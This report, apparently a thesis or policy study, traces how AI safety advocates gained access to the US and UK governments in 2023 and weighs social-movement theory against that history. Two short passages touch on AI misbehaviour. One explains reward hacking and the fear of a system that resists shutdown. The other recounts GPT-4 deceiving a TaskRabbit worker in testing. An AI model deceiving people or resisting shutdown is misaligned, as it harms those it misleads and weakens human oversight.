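# The 2023 opening for AI safety in Washington and London

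## How AI safety reached heads of government in 2023

In 2023 the leaders of the United States and the United Kingdom took up the idea that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe. President Joe Biden's White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies in July and issued an executive order on AI in October. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's government funded a taskforce to work on the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models, and hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November. Before 2023, only a small circle of people had pressed for such attention, and officials thinking about AI had mostly focused on other issues.

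Scholars of social movements attribute sudden access like this partly to conditions outside the movement: powerful allies, an executive willing and able to act on outsiders' proposals, and disagreement among people who already have influence. Any of these, or some combination, could explain what happened in 2023.

### The advocates before 2023

AI safety advocates, the people and organisations that press governments to act on catastrophic risks from advanced AI, including misuse for weapons and loss of human control, were few in number. In *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk*, published in January 2023, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours estimated that about 400 people worldwide worked directly on preventing an AI-related existential catastrophe, meaning one that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The 90 percent interval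 ran from 200 to 1,000. About three quarters of the 400 did technical research, which leaves roughly 100 people for strategy, governance research and advocacy combined.

Funding was also modest. 80,000 Hours estimated in *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* that about $50 million went into reducing the worst risks from AI in 2020, while companies spent billions on making AI more capable. The largest funder in 2023 was Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), financed mainly by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried also gave heavily through the FTX Future Fund for part of 2022, until his exchange went bankrupt that November.

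Many advocates came from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to choose how to do the most good. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes a typical path into the field, in which a computer science student joins a campus group, reads the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the online forums and takes a job at a company that builds language models. The paper attributes the community's influence largely to its members' positions in technology firms, universities and policy organisations. The community had no clear boundaries or formal membership, and *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* (Frazier, 2024) treats shared worries as the basis for belonging to it.

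The network had organised in public before. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, describes two earlier conferences. One in Puerto Rico in January 2015 led to an open letter for safe and beneficial AI with more than 8,000 signatures, and another at Asilomar in California in 2017 produced principles that several thousand researchers signed. Belfield judged that the AI community already had access to top decision-makers in companies and governments. But Belfield's "AI community" included campaigners against autonomous weapons, critics of biased algorithms and Google employees protesting against military contracts, so this is little evidence of how far concern about catastrophic risk in particular had spread.

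Concern about catastrophic AI risk had not spread far in Britain before 2023. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, date the first British worries to around 2012, when the London company DeepMind began to impress people. Parliament and regulators were focused on other matters. A House of Lords committee considered superintelligent machines in 2018 and concluded that the real opportunities and risks of AI were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". The government proposed work on catastrophic dangers in a section at the end of its 2021 National AI Strategy. In a policy paper of July 2022, it told regulators to concentrate on "high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks".

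### What they feared, and what others feared

Misuse is the simpler of the advocates' two main fears. An AI system that can help a chemist or a biologist can also help someone make a weapon, and *Summary of 80k's AI problem profile* says that a single malicious person might be enough. The summary also mentions AI-driven surveillance that keeps a totalitarian regime in power, and the chance that AI raises the risk of nuclear war, though it says AI might also lower that risk.

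Loss of control could arise from the way AI systems are trained. Engineers reward results they can measure, but those results can differ from what they want. The system may then collect the reward without doing the job, a fault that researchers call reward hacking. This is a nuisance in a weak system, but the advocates feared a system far more capable than its makers that competently pursued the wrong aim and resisted being switched off because it could not achieve that aim while off. 80,000 Hours put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century at around 10 percent, while noting that some experts thought it as low as 0.5 percent and others well above 50 percent. Such a wide range of estimates gave ministers a reason to investigate the risk, but not a basis for deciding how much to spend on it.

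AI ethics advocates press governments to act on harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance and loss of work. If a hiring program rejects qualified women, a safety researcher tends to see a badly specified objective, while an ethics researcher sees a system that has learned from past injustice and now repeats it at scale. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025 and found that over 80 percent of collaborations stayed within one of the two fields. However, 51 percent of researchers with two or more papers had written work that matched keywords from both fields.

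In Washington, the ethics side gained influence before the safety side did. In October 2022, before safety advocates approached officials, the White House science office published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which set out five principles: safe and effective systems, protection against algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and a human alternative.

### ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the call for a pause

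OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that writes fluent text on almost any subject, on 30 November 2022, and a stronger successor model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. The advocates' arguments were years old by then, but ChatGPT let anyone, including ministers, type a question and see how far the technology had come. Belfield had listed conditions under which expert networks tend to sway policy, including an issue that is both uncertain and prominent and a debate whose terms are not yet fixed. ChatGPT made the issue prominent. Ritchie and colleagues recount that in Britain it also strengthened the suspicion that light-touch regulation would not be enough.

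GPT-4 also gave the advocates a concrete example to cite. According to OpenAI's own safety documentation, testers had prompted the model into tricking a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit into solving a Captcha, the puzzle websites use to keep out bots. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) cited this example alongside a 2022 experiment in which researchers used a drug-discovery model to design biochemical weapons.

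The institute is a non-profit that the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped to found in 2014. Its open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), bears the date 22 March and reached the wider press a week later. The institute's staff wrote it after consulting the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, among others. They asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, publicly and verifiably, and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. During the pause, developers and independent experts were to agree on safety rules that outsiders would audit. The letter also contained a longer programme for governments:

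- new regulators dedicated to AI
- tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
- watermarks to tell real content from synthetic
- auditing and certification
- liability for harm that AI causes
- public funding for safety research
- institutions to cope with economic and political disruption

Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Bengio signed the letter. Fortune (2023) counted over 1,100 signatures on 29 March, and the total later passed 31,000. Some early signatures were false because the letter leaked before the institute had a way to check them.

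Neither government took up the pause. At the White House briefing on 30 March, the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, said that the Blueprint already addressed many of the letter's concerns and that a "comprehensive process" was under way. The room laughed when a reporter then read out a prediction by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, that everyone on Earth would die without an indefinite halt. Five days later Biden met his science advisers and said that it remained to be seen whether AI was dangerous (Miller, 2023, *Biden warns tech execs that they must ‘address the risks to society’*).

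The letter's call for a halt came at an awkward time for the British government. On 29 March, just as newspapers were reporting it, Michelle Donelan (2023), in *Publication of AI Regulation White Paper*, told the chair of the Commons science committee about a new policy built around AI's economic and social benefits. The government did not reply officially to the letter until 17 April, when the technology minister Paul Scully (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written parliamentary answer, mentioned the doubtful signatures and said that some researchers whose work the letter cited had objected to it. He also said the letter was "not expressly targeted towards the UK or any other government", a weak point because it explicitly asked governments to step in. In Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the Foreign Office gave the same reply to a question about seeking a pause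 through the UN Security Council.

Frazier correctly concludes that the letter calling for a pause did nothing to slow AI development, but it was more effective at getting the subject discussed. Dragoş Tudorache, who was steering the EU's AI law through the European Parliament, said that Sunak began sounding the alarm in earnest only after the letter, according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023). Tudorache thought British policy was weak and had a rival law to promote, so he was not a neutral source, but the order of events fits his account.

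### The extinction statement and public opinion

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence declaring that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. It did not call for a pause, a regulator or a law. A forum announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, described the statement's purpose as making the risk a respectable topic of discussion. Because the statement was so short, prospective signatories had very little to disagree with.

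The statement on extinction risk mattered because of who signed it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the chief executives of the three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Fortune (2023) counted over 300 signatories on the day. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted one absence, the leaders of Meta. A sceptical official could dismiss the earlier pause letter as an attempt by outsiders to halt an industry they did not run, but that objection no longer worked once the people running the industry had signed.

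Both governments responded more seriously this time than the White House had two months earlier, when the subject drew laughter in the briefing room. Sunak shared the statement online and said he wanted people to be reassured that the government was "looking very carefully at this" (STV News, *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*). A week later, on his way to see Biden, he told reporters that he wished to avoid scaremongering, but he appeared to accept the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war (LBC, *Experts say AI could pose same risks as nuclear war and pandemics*, 2023). Biden told graduating Air Force cadets on 1 June that he had met eight leading AI scientists in the Oval Office and that some were "very worried" about AI overtaking human thinking and planning. *Biden says artificial intelligence scientists worried about tech overtaking human thinking*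 (Musto, 2023) also reports that a National Security Council spokesman said the government took the danger "extremely seriously".

Sunak had already discussed the subject with AI executives when the statement appeared. He met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei on 24 May, six days earlier, and the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) lists "existential threats" among the risks they discussed. He used the statement later, quoting it in full in October when he set out why Britain was hosting a summit, according to the UK Government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023).

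Public opinion leaned the same way in polls. The Center for AI Safety's press release cited a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future. In August the Pew Research Center found that 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 38 percent the previous December. Pew's question covers all kinds of concern, including lost jobs and lost privacy, and neither result shows that voters considered AI nearly as important as the cost of living. Leaders could speak about AI risk in 2023 with little danger of offending the public, but it is much harder to argue that public pressure forced them to.

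### The year's main government events

- 29 March, London: the government publishes its AI white paper, which relies on existing regulators.
- 30 March, Washington: the White House answers the pause letter by pointing to its Blueprint.
- 4 April, Washington: Biden discusses AI with his council of science advisers.
- 24 April, London: the government announces £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce.
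- 4 May, Washington: Vice President Kamala Harris meets the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and Biden drops in.
- 24 May, London: Sunak meets the chief executives of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.
- 8 June, Washington: Sunak and Biden agree to work together on AI safety, a day after Britain announces its summit.
- 18 June, London: the government names the technology investor Ian Hogarth as chair of the Taskforce.
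- 20 June, San Francisco: Biden meets eight AI experts from universities and advocacy groups.
- 21 July, Washington: seven AI companies make voluntary commitments at the White House.
- September, London: the Taskforce becomes the Frontier AI Taskforce.
- 26 October, London: Sunak gives his speech on AI risk and promises an AI Safety Institute, a government body to test advanced models.
- 30 October, Washington: Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
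- 1 November, London: Harris announces a US AI Safety Institute.
- 1–2 November, Bletchley Park: Britain hosts the AI Safety Summit, and the Taskforce turns into the UK AI Safety Institute.

### Four measures of access

People working on AI safety had unusual access to government in 2023 compared with the years just before, when perhaps 100 people worked on the politics of the problem and a Lords committee could set the whole subject aside in a sentence. But meeting a leader in the Cabinet Room is very different from getting a line into an executive order. Four measures distinguish these kinds of success: meetings with leaders, posts in government, influence on drafts, and public money.

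Meetings are the easiest form of contact to document and the easiest to overrate, because a guest list does not show whose case the president found persuasive. For the session of 4 May, the White House (2023) listed ten senior officials, including the chief of staff and the national security adviser, and four company heads, but nobody from an independent safety organisation. Two of the company heads, Altman and Amodei, signed the extinction statement less than four weeks later, so people who shared the advocates' concerns were present, but they also had products to sell. At Biden's San Francisco meeting in June, the guests named in the Los Angeles Times' *In San Francisco, Biden says AI has ‘enormous promise’* (2023) included Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, and the children's advocate Jim Steyer. Both were better known for criticising harms that AI and social media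 were already doing, so AI ethics advocates had access to the president as well.

A post in government lasts longer than a meeting and can let its holder hire people, spend a budget and write the next paper. How much a post matters depends on the power that comes with it, which is considerable for the chair of a body that tests models but may be almost none for a member of an advisory panel.

Influence on drafts means that a policy text contains something because the advocates proposed it. This is probably the most valuable form of access and certainly the hardest to prove, since officials can arrive at the same idea unaided. In his answer on the pause letter, for example, Scully described the government's plan for a central unit to monitor AI risks as "aligned with the calls to action in FLI's letter". The plan did match the letter, but it came from a white paper that the government published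 on the same day the press reported the letter. A resemblance counts as influence only if there is also evidence of how the proposal reached the text, such as an adviser who passed it on or a drafter who acknowledges it.

The purpose of public money matters more than the amount. Smithsonian Magazine's *White House Urges A.I. Leaders to Consider the Technology’s Risks* reported that on 4 May the US administration announced $140 million for seven new national AI research institutes, but this money supported AI research in general. Britain's initial £100 million for the Taskforce was more than double what 80,000 Hours thought the world had spent on the worst AI risks in 2020. Yet in May the Taskforce still had two jobs, advancing AI safety and helping Britain use AI in its public services, and how much of the money would go to safety depended on who ran it.

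## What a political opportunity is and how its parts can be told apart

Scholars of social movements use "political opportunity" to mean features of the political setting, outside a movement's control, that raise or lower its chance of being heard or changing policy. These take several forms. A government body can turn towards AI safety because its chair believes in the cause, because a prime minister is willing to appoint such a chair, or because ministers who disagree with one another look for experts to back them. The idea is about fifty years old, and scholars still argue over it. It was developed to explain marches and sit-ins, so it needs some adjusting to explain meetings in the Cabinet Room.

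### From city protests to a general theory

In 1970 the political scientist Michael Lipsky pointed out that analysts talked of thaws and retrenchments in communist countries but treated American politics as if it were always equally open. *Conceptual origins, current problems, future direction* (McAdam 1996) begins its history of the concept of political opportunity with this observation.

Peter Eisinger soon tested the idea in *The Conditions of Protest Behavior in American Cities* (1972), a working paper that became a journal article in 1973. He collected reports of 120 protests against local government from six months of newspapers in 43 American cities. A city was open if groups could win council seats and officials responded to what residents wanted, and closed if a few people held power and did not respond. If people protest because they are shut out, the most closed cities should have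 the most protest. If they also protest because they have begun to get somewhere and are impatient for more, protest should peak in partly open cities.

The evidence fitted impatience better as an explanation. Of the 17 cities with a mayor and council, 11 had three or more protests, compared with 8 of the 26 run by an appointed manager, even though voters can hold a mayor to account more easily than a manager. Black residents also protested more in cities where they held a fairer share of council seats. These relationships are modest, with the form of government, the way a city elected its council and the role of parties together accounting for 17 percent of the variation in protest. Eisinger left riots out, arguing that rioters, unlike protesters, had stopped weighing the consequences of what they did. McAdam and Meyer (2004), in *Protest and Political Opportunities*, both mistakenly describe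 the subject as riots.

Eisinger found that protesters got to speak to the officials they were targeting in 58 percent of cases but won concessions in only 15 percent. A meeting with the president in 2023 counts only as access until someone shows that it changed a policy text or a budget.

Charles Tilly's *From Mobilization to Revolution* (1978) turned the idea into a broader model of politics. Tilly called any group that pools its resources to influence a government a contender. Some contenders are members of the polity, with "routine, low-cost access" to resources that the government controls, and all the others are challengers. A group's opportunity then has three parts:

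- power, or how much the group gets back for its efforts
- repression, or how much other groups and the government raise the cost of those efforts
- "opportunity/threat", or how far others are vulnerable to the group's new claims, or are about to make claims that would hurt it

In these terms, AI safety advocates were mostly challengers before 2023, and whether they became members that year is an open question. One visit to the Oval Office would not make them members, because membership requires routine access. Tilly also admitted that the model did not account for time, so it could not show how a group's actions change its later chances.

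Sidney Tarrow and Doug McAdam added change over time to the concept. Tarrow's study covered Italy from 1965 to 1975. Meyer recounts that openings in government there made protest easier, early protesters encouraged others, and then violence brought repression while some activists moved into ordinary politics. Tarrow's review *National Politics and Collective Action* credited the research of the 1980s with returning politics to the centre of the study of movements. Tarrow later defined political opportunities as consistent, though not necessarily formal or permanent, features of the political environment that give people a reason to act by changing what they expect to achieve. This definition covers an approachable president as well as a constitution.

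McAdam's 1982 history of the American civil rights movement traced one movement over decades. The Southern cotton economy collapsed, Black families moved to Northern cities where they could vote, and lynchings became rarer. These changes made organising safer and gave politicians more reason to care about Black voters. They would mean little to a peace campaigner or an AI researcher, so McAdam later tried to list the parts of a political opportunity in terms that would apply to other movements.

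### McAdam's four dimensions

The 1996 list, which Goodwin and Jasper (1999), in *Caught in a Winding, Snarling Vine*, reproduce in full, has four dimensions:

1. how open or closed the institutions of the political system are
2. how stable the alignments among elites are
3. whether the movement has allies among elites
4. how able and how inclined the state is to repress

For 2023, openness mostly means executive openness, meaning the readiness and legal power of a president's or prime minister's office to take up outsiders' proposals. The voluntary commitments, the executive order, the Taskforce and the summit all came from the White House or Sunak's government, which acted without waiting for a legislature to pass an AI law. A leader may be ready to take up a proposal but lack the legal power to enact it without a legislature. Goodwin and Jasper criticise McAdam for blurring this distinction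 in the case of repression, where his list does not separate the force a state has from its decision to use it.

This report treats unstable alignments as elite division, meaning disagreement among people with power or influence, which may lead some of them to seek outside support. An elite ally is someone with money, office, expertise or standing who advances the advocates' aims but does not make the final decision. Studies of other movements provide some evidence for both. Jenkins, Jacobs and Agnone (2003), in *Political Opportunities and African-American Protest, 1948–1997*, found that divided government expanded the opportunities for Black protest. A study of homeless people's groups in American cities, included in Meyer's survey of tests of the theory, found that the groups had more influence on policy when they had sympathetic allies.

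Repression explains little here because police treatment of AI safety advocates did not change between 2022 and 2023. Goodwin and Jasper argue more generally that movements of people with full citizenship rights do not face the routine repression that the theory assumes, so they do not have to wait for it to lift. Tilly's definition of repression is wider than police force and would include anything that makes action harder, perhaps even ridicule. But people in the White House press room were still laughing at warnings about AI at the end of March 2023, and the first meetings with company heads followed within weeks.

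### Can the concept explain anything at all?

Goodwin and Jasper argue that users of the concept face a dilemma. If political opportunity means everything that affects people's chance to act together, then movements need it by definition. If it means a short list such as McAdam's, it fails to explain many movements. They note that other contributors to the book containing McAdam's list kept adding to it, including the legitimacy of the state and the international environment. A study of the American movement against intervention in Central America even counted President Reagan's preoccupation with the region as an opportunity, although the movement was protesting his policy there. William Gamson and David Meyer had already warned that the concept might become "a sponge that soaks up virtually every aspect of the social movement environment". McAdam replied that their own definition was making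 the problem worse.

Some cases also fit the concept poorly. The gay rights movement took off after the Stonewall riot of June 1969, a few months after Richard Nixon entered the White House, and McAdam conceded that opportunities seemed to be shrinking at the time. Goodwin later had a large team of scholars check 100 books on different movements for the four dimensions, and Meyer reports that they found at least one in just 59. The test was rough, because the sample included artistic movements such as the Harlem Renaissance and the coders often disagreed. But Ruud Koopmans, who thinks that more precise use can partly repair the concept, points out that the same variable, such as repression or a left-wing government, sometimes has opposite effects in different studies.

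Tarrow (1999), in *Paradigm Warriors*, accused the critics of attacking a caricature. Tarrow sketched two deliberately silly histories of the 1994 rebellion in Chiapas, Mexico, one explaining it entirely by openings in the political system and the other entirely by indigenous identity. Tarrow argued that serious researchers had always combined opportunities with social networks, familiar forms of protest and shared beliefs. McAdam, Tarrow and Tilly, in *Dynamics of Contention* (2001), then partly accepted the criticism. They criticised static models, including their own, and looked instead for mechanisms that recur in many conflicts, such as brokerage and the defection of elites. According to *Social Movement Theory Today* (2010), they also admitted paying too much attention to how conflicts begin and too little to their later phases.

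Tarrow's reply is fair to the research but does not resolve the dilemma. Anyone who already knows that advocates got into Downing Street can always find a feature of British politics that seems to have helped. The best protection is to choose a short list of features beforehand and say what evidence would count against each one. Such a list will leave out some things that mattered. ChatGPT clearly helped the advocates, but it was a product launch, and counting it as a political opportunity would again stretch the term to cover anything that helped.

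Goodwin and Jasper also think scholars often mistake the results of a movement's strategy for fixed structures, a criticism that is harder to answer. They sort the conditions around a movement by whether the movement can affect them. A movement may simply find a sympathetic official, for example, but it may also have trained that person, paid for the research that persuaded them or helped them into the job. An ally gained through such work is partly the movement's own achievement and only partly an opportunity in the strict sense.

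### Perception, protest and policy

McAdam wanted to keep opportunities separate from people's perceptions of them. Gamson and Meyer doubted that anyone could, because culture and interpretation pervade political institutions. According to Meyer and Minkoff's *Conceptualizing Political Opportunity* (2004), they also thought that activists are too optimistic by temperament to calculate the odds carefully, so they keep trying and sometimes succeed. If that is right, the timing of a breakthrough depends more on the people receiving the message than on the people sending it. AI safety advocates partly fit this picture, since they had been producing open letters and statements of principles from 2015 onwards. But the pause letter, which followed GPT-4 by about a week, looks more like an attempt to use a moment that its writers had recognised.

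Meyer and Minkoff tested both views on the American civil rights movement from 1955 to 1985. They based a "structural" model on changes in rules and power, such as voter registration, and assumed that activists are always trying. They based a "signal" model on things activists could see and respond to, such as a favourable mention of civil rights in the president's State of the Union address, and mostly allowed a year for the response. They applied each model to three outcomes: protests, new organisations and the budget of the federal Commission on Civil Rights.

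Protest peaked in the first half of the 1960s, but the commission's budget grew substantially from 1970 to 1978, while protest was declining. In the full structural model, protest was more frequent under Democratic presidents and less frequent as civil rights funding rose. The conditions that encourage protest therefore differ from those that change policy. Meyer found something similar in the campaign against nuclear weapons, which reached the widest public when the government was most hostile. Visible activism is least likely when a president welcomes activists into the White House and adopts their aims.

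The lack of large AI safety marches in 2023 is not evidence against a political opportunity, because people who can telephone an official have less reason to protest. The outcomes to explain are meetings, appointments, drafts and funding. Findings about protest, including Eisinger's curve and the effect of divided government, can suggest possible causes of these outcomes but cannot establish the actual ones.

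### Policy windows and expert communities

Many people describe 2023 as a window, a term the political scientist John Kingdon popularized in the 1980s. He studied how subjects reach the top of the US government's agenda and described three largely independent streams: problems that officials have noticed, proposals that specialists have ready, and politics, which includes the public mood and changes of administration. A policy window is a short period in which a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide. Someone still has to connect them, and Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs.

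A political opportunity is a condition that can last for decades, while a policy window is brief. A window also depends on a ready proposal, which advocates can write themselves, whereas a political opportunity is by definition outside their control. ChatGPT's release fits Kingdon's scheme as the event that made officials notice a problem. But ministers everywhere could use ChatGPT, so its release alone cannot explain why London built a testing body and offered to host a summit. Allies, executive openness and elite division may explain who could use the window, and for what. Goodwin and Jasper dislike the image of a window that is either open or shut, because institutions usually steer political action down some routes and away from others. In 2023, for example, the US and British governments would not take up a moratorium, but both were willing to talk about testing.

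Peter Haas's idea of an epistemic community, which he set out most fully in 1992, describes the people doing the persuading. An epistemic community is a network of experts whose shared knowledge guides officials. Its members have recognised competence in a field, and they agree on what causes a problem, how to tell whether a claim is valid, which values are at stake and what kind of policy they want. They matter most when officials are uncertain about what is going on and need guidance. One of Haas's main cases was the scientists who guided Mediterranean governments on pollution.

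AI safety advocates had some of these features. Officials were uncertain, and Bengio and Hinton gave the network scientific standing. But the advocates had much weaker agreement on how to test a claim. Ecologists can measure pollution in a bay, but nobody could measure the chance of losing control of a future AI system, which is one reason estimates of the risk varied so widely. Prominent researchers outside the network rejected the whole concern. The advocates looked like an epistemic community to officials who met only them, but officials who had also met their critics saw them as one side of a dispute.

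### Is an inside network a social movement?

AI safety is not a social movement under some well-known definitions. Goodwin and Jasper quote Tarrow's 1994 definition, which requires disruptive direct action, and McAdam's from 1982, which refers to the organised efforts of "excluded groups". People who advise ministers, work at leading AI companies or receive grants from a billionaire's foundation are not excluded in any ordinary sense, and most of them took no disruptive action.

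Other scholars draw the boundary more loosely. Tilly held that the main difference between "normal" and "abnormal" political action is the power of the groups involved, so the same cause can use a petition one year and a private briefing the next. *sm theory lecture* (2014), a University of Wisconsin lecture, warns against sorting cases into movements and everything else, and notes that popular upsurges often occur alongside interventions by elites.

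The AI safety network had a public side that resembles a movement, with open letters that thousands of strangers signed. Its inner circle looked more like an interest group with unusually good scientific contacts. Tilly's word "contender" covers both. Movement scholars' findings about allies, access and elite quarrels apply reasonably well to such a network, but their findings about mass protest are of little use here. Borrowing their terms also carries a real danger, because if the advocates were themselves part of the elite, the movement's "elite allies" may simply have been its members.

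### Sorting people by the role they held

The parts of a political opportunity are harder to tell apart when people move between outside groups and government. If a researcher leaves a think tank for the White House and helps write an order, one historian could credit the order to an ally, while another could credit the same work to an open executive.

Classifying people by the role they held when they acted settles most such cases. Someone without a government post is an outside advocate or an outside ally. Someone who has a post but not the final say is an ally in office if they advance the advocates' aims. Whoever makes the final decision acts for the executive. Appointing someone is a separate act from what the appointee later does, and knowingly appointing an advocate is evidence of executive openness.

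Jason Matheny left the Biden White House in 2022 to run RAND, a research institute, so anything he did for the cause in 2023 counts as the work of an outside ally. Ben Buchanan, previously a scholar at Georgetown University, was a White House official in 2023, so he counts as an ally in office that year. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, also counts as an ally in office for his work representing Sunak in preparing the summit. Ian Hogarth was an outsider until June, when he took office as chair of the Taskforce.

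The rule doesn't account for loyalty, so it misses cases where an official still thinks like the think tank he or she came from, or owes the job to it. It relies on posts because their start and end dates are on record, whereas loyalty usually has to be guessed.

### What each explanation predicts

If allies mattered most, the final commitments and orders should contain proposals that allies had written down earlier. Stronger evidence would be details that few other people were suggesting, such as a particular threshold or a new kind of institution. If the allies' distinctive proposals disappeared and only widely shared ideas survived, that would count against this explanation. Omissions are also evidence, because an ally may have got a proposal accepted by first removing what the advocates most wanted. Hanspeter Kriesi, whom Goodwin and Jasper quote, warned that a powerful ally brings resources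 but can cause a movement to lose its independence.

If executive openness mattered most, access should shrink when the leader changes, even if the allies remain. Sunak left office in July 2024 and Biden in January 2025, so this can be tested in both capitals, though imperfectly. Allies in office often leave with the leader who appointed them, so the comparison has to rest mainly on people outside government, who kept their money, expertise and contacts. A new leader may also face a different economy and public mood. If the same outsiders kept the same access under the successor, executive openness in 2023 would look much less important.

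If division among elites gave advocates their opening, there should be evidence of officials using them against rivals. A minister might quote a famous scientist to overrule a sceptical department, or one agency might bring in outside experts to take control of a subject from another. The dispute has to start before officials invite the advocates in, because a later dispute may be a result of the advocates' access. If every faction welcomed them at about the same time, division probably had little to do with it.

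More than one of these predictions can hold, because an ally's draft is useless unless someone in the leader's office will read it. The most important condition was the one whose absence would have changed the outcome most.

### Necessary conditions, sufficient conditions and process tracing

A condition is necessary if the outcome cannot happen without it, and sufficient if the outcome always follows from it. Biden's signature was necessary for Executive Order 14110, since an unsigned draft has no force. It was not sufficient for the order to include any particular clause, because he would also have signed a version without that clause.

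Movement scholars have often been careless about whether a condition is necessary, sufficient or merely common. Goodwin and Jasper point out that McAdam and two co-editors call political opportunities a "necessary prerequisite" while claiming only that "most" movements begin with them. One clear exception refutes a claim of necessity, while refuting a claim of sufficiency takes a case in which the condition was present and nothing happened. Washington and London both gave advocates access in 2023, so comparing them can show that a condition was not necessary if it was absent in one capital. Showing that a condition was not sufficient requires looking at other years, such as 2021 or 2022, when some of the same allies were already at work and governments paid them little attention.

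Two capitals are too few for statistics, so researchers rely heavily on process tracing, which means following the evidence within one case from the supposed cause to the outcome. Suppose that a think tank sends the White House a memo in May proposing that AI companies report their largest training runs, and that an order in October requires such reports. If officials had already drafted the rule in April, the memo cannot have caused it. Political scientists call this a hoop test, which can rule an explanation out but cannot confirm it. An email in which the drafter pastes the memo's wording into the text would be a smoking gun, meaning strong evidence that the memo had an effect. The investigator then has to test rival explanations in the same way, and ask whether a company or a government department had proposed the rule earlier.

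Notes and drafts from a leader's office can stay private for years, so a missing email is weak evidence that nobody sent one. Dates are easier to find, and if officials wrote down a proposal before the advocates arrived, that is strong evidence against the advocates' claim to credit for it.

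## Elite allies in Washington

AI safety advocates had allies in Washington well before ChatGPT made their subject prominent. Open Philanthropy began funding an AI think tank there in 2019. Its first director, Jason Matheny, went to the White House in 2021 and then to RAND, a large research institute that has worked for the US government for 75 years. Ben Buchanan also moved from the think tank to the White House and was still there in 2023. These people and organisations provided money, staff and policy proposals. Former President Barack Obama, who was not part of this network, lent his standing and his access to almost anyone he wanted to call.

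### Open Philanthropy and CSET

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank that focused at first on AI and national security. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* argues that if AI kept improving, people would ask governments to act more often, and the results would depend on details that nobody could yet foresee. The foundation therefore paid for well-informed advisers rather than backing a particular law. It also thought that national security officials cared too much about technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents and can feed an arms race.

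Regulation was not the aim at that point. The foundation worried that heavy government involvement in AI might be premature and harmful, and one risk it listed for the grant was that CSET might prompt such involvement by drawing attention to AI.

Much of the case for the grant rested on Matheny. Matheny (2023) told a Senate committee that he had directed the research agency of the US intelligence community and served on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Open Philanthropy asked people in defence and intelligence about him and concluded that they respected him. It also believed he shared its interest in "cost-effective ways of doing as much good as possible", which is close to a definition of effective altruism. The foundation wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if he left. He left in March 2021, and the foundation gave CSET another large grant that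 August.

Published figures for these grants differ. *CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025*, an article in Georgetown's student newspaper, The Hoya, put the August 2021 grant at $42 million, but Open Philanthropy lists it at $38.92 million. With the original $55 million and another $8 million from January 2021, the foundation's figures total $101.92 million. Press reports that give $97 million probably added $42 million to $55 million and left out the January grant.

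CSET had other funders besides Open Philanthropy. Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* records a $2 million grant in November 2019 for CSET's CyberAI project, which Buchanan directed, and the foundation added $3 million in 2022. These grants were much smaller than Open Philanthropy's, but they funded the part of CSET where Buchanan worked.

One of CSET's stated goals was to prepare its people "for key roles within the policy community", so the plan was working when Matheny and Buchanan went into government. CSET is an awkward example of a political opportunity because the movement's own largest funder had built the institution and chosen its leader. But the funder could not control the 2020 election or the new administration's wish to hire these people.

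### Matheny and Buchanan in the White House

Matheny worked at the White House from March 2021 to June 2022, on the National Security Council and in the science office. While there he hired Buchanan, according to documents that the Washington Examiner obtained under the Freedom of Information Act and described in *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (April 2026).

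Matheny made the appointment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets federal agencies borrow specialists from universities and think tanks for jobs that are hard to fill. These specialists usually stay on their home employer's payroll, so Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed the university each month. Taxpayers, not Open Philanthropy, therefore paid for his work, but he still had a post at a university whose AI think tank depended on the foundation's money.

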